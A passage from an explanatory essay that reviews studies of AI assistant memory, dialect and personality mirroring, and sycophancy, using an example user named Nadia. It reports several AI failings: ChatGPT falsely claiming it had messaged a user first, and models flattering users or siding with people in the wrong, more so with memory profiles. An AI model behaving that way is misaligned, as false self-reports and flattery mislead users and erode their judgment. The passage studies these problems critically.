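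This fits both main explanations of creepiness, broken norms and uncertainty about the system. But the figures don't prove that surprise causes discomfort, because someone who disliked an inference may have rated it lower on every question. The middle row is also based on only 12 inferences.

Part of the surprise may come from users not knowing how the products work. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews, centred on ChatGPT's memory feature, in which users had quite different ideas of what memory was. Users who misunderstand what an assistant stores will probably also misjudge what it can infer.

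### Wrong guesses and unwelcome truths

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated 22 inferences (10% of the total) as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software wrongly attributed a detail from it to them. Another had asked for something once, and the software described it as a habit. Participants wanted to be able to correct such mistakes.

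Another 15 inferences were accurate but still made people uncomfortable. They concerned matters such as gender identity, emotional difficulties and unpublished research. A developer could fix the 22 mistakes by making the software more accurate, but that would not reduce the discomfort caused by accurate inferences.

Participants also saw no use for 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Another agreed with a conclusion about how she planned things but couldn't see "why it would want to know that". The design view has a good solution for these cases, which is to leave out conclusions that don't help with anything the user asks for.

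Usefulness and comfort were closely correlated (0.61), and one participant was willing to "put aside" feeling "a little creeped out" if the memory saved time. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a case in which memory was useful. Before a trip, a nurse recommended four vaccinations to a ChatGPT user. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of laboratory results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Few people would object to this, although health records are among the most sensitive kinds of personal information.

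Participants were less comfortable with advertisers using inferences about them than with the AI platform doing so, and least comfortable with outside tools that would act on their behalf (2.34 out of 5). They saw the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with, but worried that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns rated their comfort with the platform at 3.56. Comfort also varied by subject. Participants rated the platform's use of inferences at 4.17 for their interests and 3.11 for their relationships.

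One participant, however, found recommendations that looked like ads less intrusive than an assistant changing how it talked to you, saying "that's when it gets creepy". People can see what an ad is for, but they may not see why an assistant's manner has changed. The survey can't show how common this view is, because every question paired a recipient with a particular use. People may have been objecting to advertisers, to targeted ads, or to both.

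The participants were also reacting to a list of conclusions that a research tool had produced and that they had agreed to look at. An assistant would normally use a conclusion in an answer instead of showing the user a list. The user, perhaps thinking about something else at the time, might find that more upsetting or not notice it at all. The study had 18 participants, most of them young and familiar with AI, so it is better evidence of the kinds of objections people have than of how common each one is.

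### The right memory at the wrong moment

An accurate and useful memory can still be unwelcome. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of AI companions and other chatbots about times when a chatbot had remembered or forgotten something. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink, and her companion reminded her that she shouldn't have anything cold. In a role-play, a companion interrupted a life-or-death fight to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

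A relevance filter wouldn't reliably prevent these mistakes, because the low mood was recent and the cold drinks were on topic. The companion went wrong by giving an old fact more weight than what the user had just said or was plainly feeling.

People also disliked it when an assistant brought up subjects they considered closed. One person had deliberately started a new chat to keep an earlier personal problem out of it, but a memory that works across all chats doesn't preserve that boundary.

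The same users enjoyed recall when it came naturally. One liked being asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried yet. The question showed that the companion remembered without mentioning its memory. By this standard, "You mentioned in March that you'd lost your job" is clumsy because it starts by pointing out that the assistant remembers.

Guo and colleagues turned what they heard into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before replying, the model checks whether each memory is still true, whether the user would allow its use, whether it adds anything, whether this is the right moment, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. In 400 comparisons across five models, two language-model judges preferred the replies written with Reconsider, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points.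 No users rated the replies, and the judges' scores varied depending on which company's model wrote the replies, so it isn't yet clear that people would find replies written with Reconsider less intrusive.

Many complaints are that chatbots remember too little. In the PAIR study, 12 of the 19 participants said the chatbot had forgotten things, and nine said corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. One user found that the chatbot treated something from three days earlier as if it had just happened.

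*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, compared a version that remembered readings from people's wearable devices with one that didn't. About 41% of people using the first version praised its memory or its use of data, compared with 14% of those using the second. Some people in the second group asked for such a feature. Like the PAIR participants, people in both groups wanted help with their own feelings, so they had more reason to want the chatbot to remember things than someone asking about a laptop.

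### When ChatGPT seemed to speak first

In all these studies, people knew they would be talking to a chatbot. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* describes a screenshot, posted by a Reddit user in 2024, in which ChatGPT appeared to start the conversation by asking, "How was your first week at high school?" When the user asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT replied that it had, to check in.

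OpenAI said that a user's message sometimes failed to send properly and reached the model blank. The model still had to reply, so it wrote something generic or drew on its memory of the user. If that happened here, ChatGPT did not initiate the conversation, and its claim to have been checking in was false. The claim also made the incident creepier by making a technical fault look intentional.

The screenshot may not be genuine. The developer Benjamin de Kraker showed that anyone could produce a similar record by using custom instructions to make ChatGPT open with a question, then deleting the first message. But OpenAI confirmed the fault, and other users reported it too. One had asked about health symptoms and was "freaked" out the following week to find a message asking how the symptoms were progressing.

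A friend who asked the same question would seem considerate. The user had also volunteered the information, and the assistant was using it for much the same purpose as before. The difference was that the assistant began the conversation. When Nadia asks about her laptop and the assistant mentions her job, she can at least see what prompted the remark. She has to guess why the assistant sent an unprompted message. Such a message also arrives at a time she didn't choose, which makes it intrusive in a nearly literal sense.

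None of the trials compared recalling a memory in answer to a question with recalling the same memory in an unprompted message. This comparison would be useful because a company that wants people to use its assistant more often has an obvious reason to send reminders. One of the companion users Guo and colleagues interviewed talked to the app every day but had turned off its unprompted messages.

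## Evidence on mirroring a user's style and opinions

The casual reply to Nadia mirrored her style, but an assistant could instead keep its usual polished style and mirror her opinion. If she had added that she was probably due a new laptop anyway, it might have agreed that six years is a good run and recommended one. Unlike copying her slang, which changes only how the advice sounds, agreeing with her changes the advice itself and could lead her to buy a laptop she doesn't need.

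### From copied gestures to copied words

The idea that imitation wins people over comes largely from research on body language. In 1999 the psychologists Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh had students describe photographs with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. When the stranger kept rubbing her face or shaking her foot, the students tended to do the same without realizing it. In a second experiment the stranger copied the postures and gestures of some students, who liked her a little more and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly than the other students did.

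In 2005 Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee tested mirroring in virtual reality. A computer-generated character argued that students should have to carry identity cards on campus. It copied some listeners' head movements after a four-second delay, and with other listeners it replayed head movements recorded from someone else. The character was more persuasive when it copied the listener, and few people noticed the copying, which is close to what people who suspect manipulation fear.

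Later results were less consistent. In 2016 Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton reported two experiments with virtual characters that copied people's head and upper-body movements. People felt slightly more rapport with these characters in the first experiment, but the researchers found no effect on rapport or trust in the second. Copying may also make people like a character less if they notice it. In a 2008 study by Bailenson and colleagues, people who noticed a character copying them tended to judge it less favourably. But the researchers couldn't control who noticed, and some people may have noticed because they already disliked the character and watched it more closely.

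Imitation may be easier to spot in text than in gestures, because a copied "lol" stays on the screen. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which researchers trained language models on individual people's social media posts. Many participants described the resulting models as creepy, invasive or uncanny. They may have disliked the imitation, the use of their posts, or both.

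### An assistant that uses your dialect

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested imitation with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered questions about hard-to-notice details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The assistant used standard American English for one video and the participant's own dialect or slang for the other.

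The researchers expected people to rely more on the assistant that talked like them. The table compares how people responded to that assistant and to the one that used standard English.

| Measure | African American English | Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Trust | Lower | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Lower | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Higher | Higher |
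| Sense of connection with the assistant | No clear difference | Higher |

For speakers of African American English, imitation slightly reduced both trust (by about 0.2 standard deviations) and reliance (by about 0.12). According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the assistant when it used standard English, but for queer slang the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

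Participants' comments help explain the results. One thought the African American English version "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Opinions of the queer slang version were more divided. One participant wrote "I enjoy being called diva!", while another pointed out that even people who use the slang don't talk like that constantly.

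GPT-4 had written the assistant's wording in advance, partly by imitating celebrities such as RuPaul, and everyone in a group got the same style however they wrote, so the assistant wasn't strictly mirroring anybody. An assistant that adopts a dialect because it infers that a user is Black is making an assumption about the user's background, unlike one that copies a single "lol" from Nadia's message. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, Black participants were already more worried about stereotyped answers.

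Basoah and colleagues also based their statistics only on people who recognized the dialect or slang, about 400 in each group. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to imitation too subtle to notice.

### Matching a personality

An assistant can also match a user's personality, for instance by being chatty with outgoing people and reserved with quiet ones. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults plan a day in New York with one of three chatbots. Each chatbot was set to low, medium or high on all five of the main traits psychologists use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability).

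People preferred the medium chatbot to the low one on all six measures, including trust, enjoyment and intelligence. Its advantage over the high one was reliable only for intelligence and likeability. This partly supports a moderate personality, but the comparison with the low chatbot is rather unfair because that chatbot was meant to be disagreeable, careless and emotionally unstable as well as reserved, traits few people would want in a travel agent.

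Participants also gave higher ratings on all six measures when the chatbot's personality was closer to their own. But none of the chatbots adapted to its user, and the medium one happened to be the closest match for most people, so it is hard to tell whether people liked it for resembling them or for being a better chatbot. When Rahman and Desai controlled for which chatbot each person had used, a closer match added little. The improvement was barely significant for trust (p = 0.049) and not significant for the other five measures.

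Earlier research on matching is mixed too. Rahman and Desai cite a study in which customers were more willing to buy when a customer-service chatbot was about as extraverted as they were. In another, people preferred a character whose personality complemented theirs, and a study of a health assistant found no benefit from matching.

### Seeming human without gaining trust

If mirroring makes an assistant seem more human, people might trust it more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the more general idea that people trust humanlike assistants more. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied the speed of its replies, asked friendly questions and adapted its personality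 to the user's style. The plainest version had none of these features.

People found the first version more humanlike and wrote more to it. They then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with a reward that depended on the outcome. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

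Adapting to the user was one of many changes, so it might have raised trust while something else lowered it. In Brazil, humanlike features increased the trust people reported, while in Japan a chatbot with a name and an informal style, but without the extra warmth, reduced it. These differences are tentative, because each version had only about 100 people per country, but they suggest that an average effect of zero could hide opposite reactions, and that a company can't assume a manner that works in one country will work in another.

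These studies offer little evidence that copying someone's manner reliably wins their trust. The assistant's warm tone in the flood-barrier experiment didn't win trust either.

### Does knowing the user make an assistant more agreeable?

OP-Bench and PersistBench found high rates of sycophancy in models with memories, but used questions designed to provoke it. Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 questions each.

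The researchers then asked five language models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten cases. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user was even partly at fault.

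Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile summarizing that history, much like an assistant's memory. The table shows how often the models were sycophantic without background and the estimated change, in percentage points, with it.

| Model | Sycophantic without background | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
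| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

Background information about the user made four of the five models more agreeable, and for three of them the profile had by far the larger effect. GPT-5.1, the newest, didn't change, so knowing about the user doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

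The profile may not have caused the whole effect, because the researchers presented it together with an instruction to personalize the answer. They suspect that such instructions can matter more than the information itself. Differing instructions were also a problem in the DeepMind trial of relationship advice.

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated, computer-generated conversations instead, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Sycophancy also showed no detectable link to how accurately a model had judged a student's personality. The models seem to have become more agreeable in general, rather than learning what a particular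 student wanted to hear.

A second test came closer to measuring whether models mirror opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no difference, but explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them.

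Whether this is a fault depends on what the student wanted. A conservative who asks for one tax policy might be glad to get a conservative one, but might also assume everyone gets the same answer.

The students never saw the advice about the ten conflicts, so this part of the study can't show whether they would have noticed the extra agreement or acted on it. The researchers also built the profiles themselves, so a company's memory system might have a larger or smaller effect.

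### A chatbot that gives ground

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) asked people how sycophantic a chatbot seemed. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a statement opposing their view, while others debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the other side. In half of the debates, the model had personal details about the participant, including age, occupation, a one-sentence self-description and the opinion they had just given.

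The chatbots changed their positions more than the people did. People who debated a chatbot changed their opinions barely more than those who only read a statement. On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot moved 1.2 points on average and the personalized one 1.5, mostly towards the participant's position. The difference between the two chatbots is small enough to be due to chance, although the paper presents it as an effect of personalization.

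Participants rated the standard chatbot's sycophancy at 4.6 out of 9 and the personalized one's at 4.4, which isn't a significant difference. Jiang and colleagues write that people "could not tell" which chatbot they were using, but this seems to mean only that nobody told them, because the researchers don't report asking anyone to guess. Each person also used just one chatbot, so they had nothing to compare it with.

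Many participants noticed the agreement, and at least half of each group rated the sycophancy at 5 or more. But they seem to have underestimated how far the chatbot had moved. The gap between a participant's position and the standard chatbot's closed by about 44% of the full scale, while participants perceived a change of about 29%. The researchers measured the chatbot's final position by asking the model for a rating after the debate. Participants didn't see this rating, so some of the movement may not have been visible in the conversation.

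A chatbot can move toward a user's view for good reason, without being sycophantic. A fair-minded opponent of tracking children by GPS, for example, should take a good argument for it into account. The experiment doesn't distinguish between shifts caused by good arguments and shifts caused by sycophancy.

### Advice that takes your side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agreement affects people. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of disputes from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had blamed the user.

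A Reddit forum isn't an ideal standard of fairness. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, acknowledges that any single human comparison is imperfect because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. For example, someone who asks an assistant to proofread an email may not want its opinion on the dispute that prompted the email.

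Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of agreement. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the model was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

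The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after agreement than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
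| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends when the AI agreed with them, yet they rated its advice more highly and trusted it more. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. The study measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologized. But in the imagined disputes, people also wrote messages to the other person, and 50% apologized or admitted fault after the AI agreed with them, compared with 75% after it disapproved.

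None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference in effect between an AI that takes your side and one that condemns you. They don't show how much of that difference comes from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry, or whether people who got agreement ended up more stubborn than if they had asked nobody.

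In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was a person trusted the writer more and thought the reply was better, but it didn't influence their judgments about the dispute any more than it did for the other group. A user can therefore be wary of an assistant in general and still be swayed by its opinion of a dispute.

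### Praise that sounds like analysis

People who got agreement from the AI described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as people who got criticism. One explanation, according to Stanford University (2026), is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead used language that sounded neutral and academic. For example, one user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

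This helps explain how people can miss agreement, but they sometimes notice it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained publicly about its excessive flattery. People also don't always notice when something copies their manner, and few of Bailenson and Yee's listeners noticed. How obvious the mirroring is may therefore matter more than whether an assistant copies a person's style or their opinion.

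An experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply took the user's side and whether its tone was warm and informal or neutral. Taking the user's side had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while tone had no detectable effect on either. This is direct evidence that agreement can influence people more than friendliness does. But the warm tone was the same for everyone, so the experiment didn't test imitation of a participant's own style.

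The claim that people punish clumsy imitation but enjoy agreement without noticing it combines results from separate studies with different participants and tasks. Basoah and colleagues directly compared an imitated dialect with standard English, but not clumsy imitation with skilful imitation. Their results support the claim for speakers of African American English, and much less clearly for people who use queer slang. People also preferred agreement in a direct comparison, but the only alternative was disapproval. The evidence that people don't notice agreement is weaker, because neither Cheng and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report asking participants to pick the more sycophantic of two replies.

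A friendly tone may make an AI's agreement less convincing. In the experiment that varied tone, siding with the user raised people's trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. Jain and colleagues cite a similar result from Sun and Wang, who found that agreeable behaviour increased trust when a model was less friendly. People may take agreement less seriously when the assistant seems eager to please than when it sounds detached.

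A company that responded to complaints by removing slang, emojis and compliments could therefore make its assistant less irritating without making its advice more independent. Nadia might dismiss "omg yes treat yourself" but believe a serious paragraph explaining that replacing the laptop after six years would be a reasonable investment.
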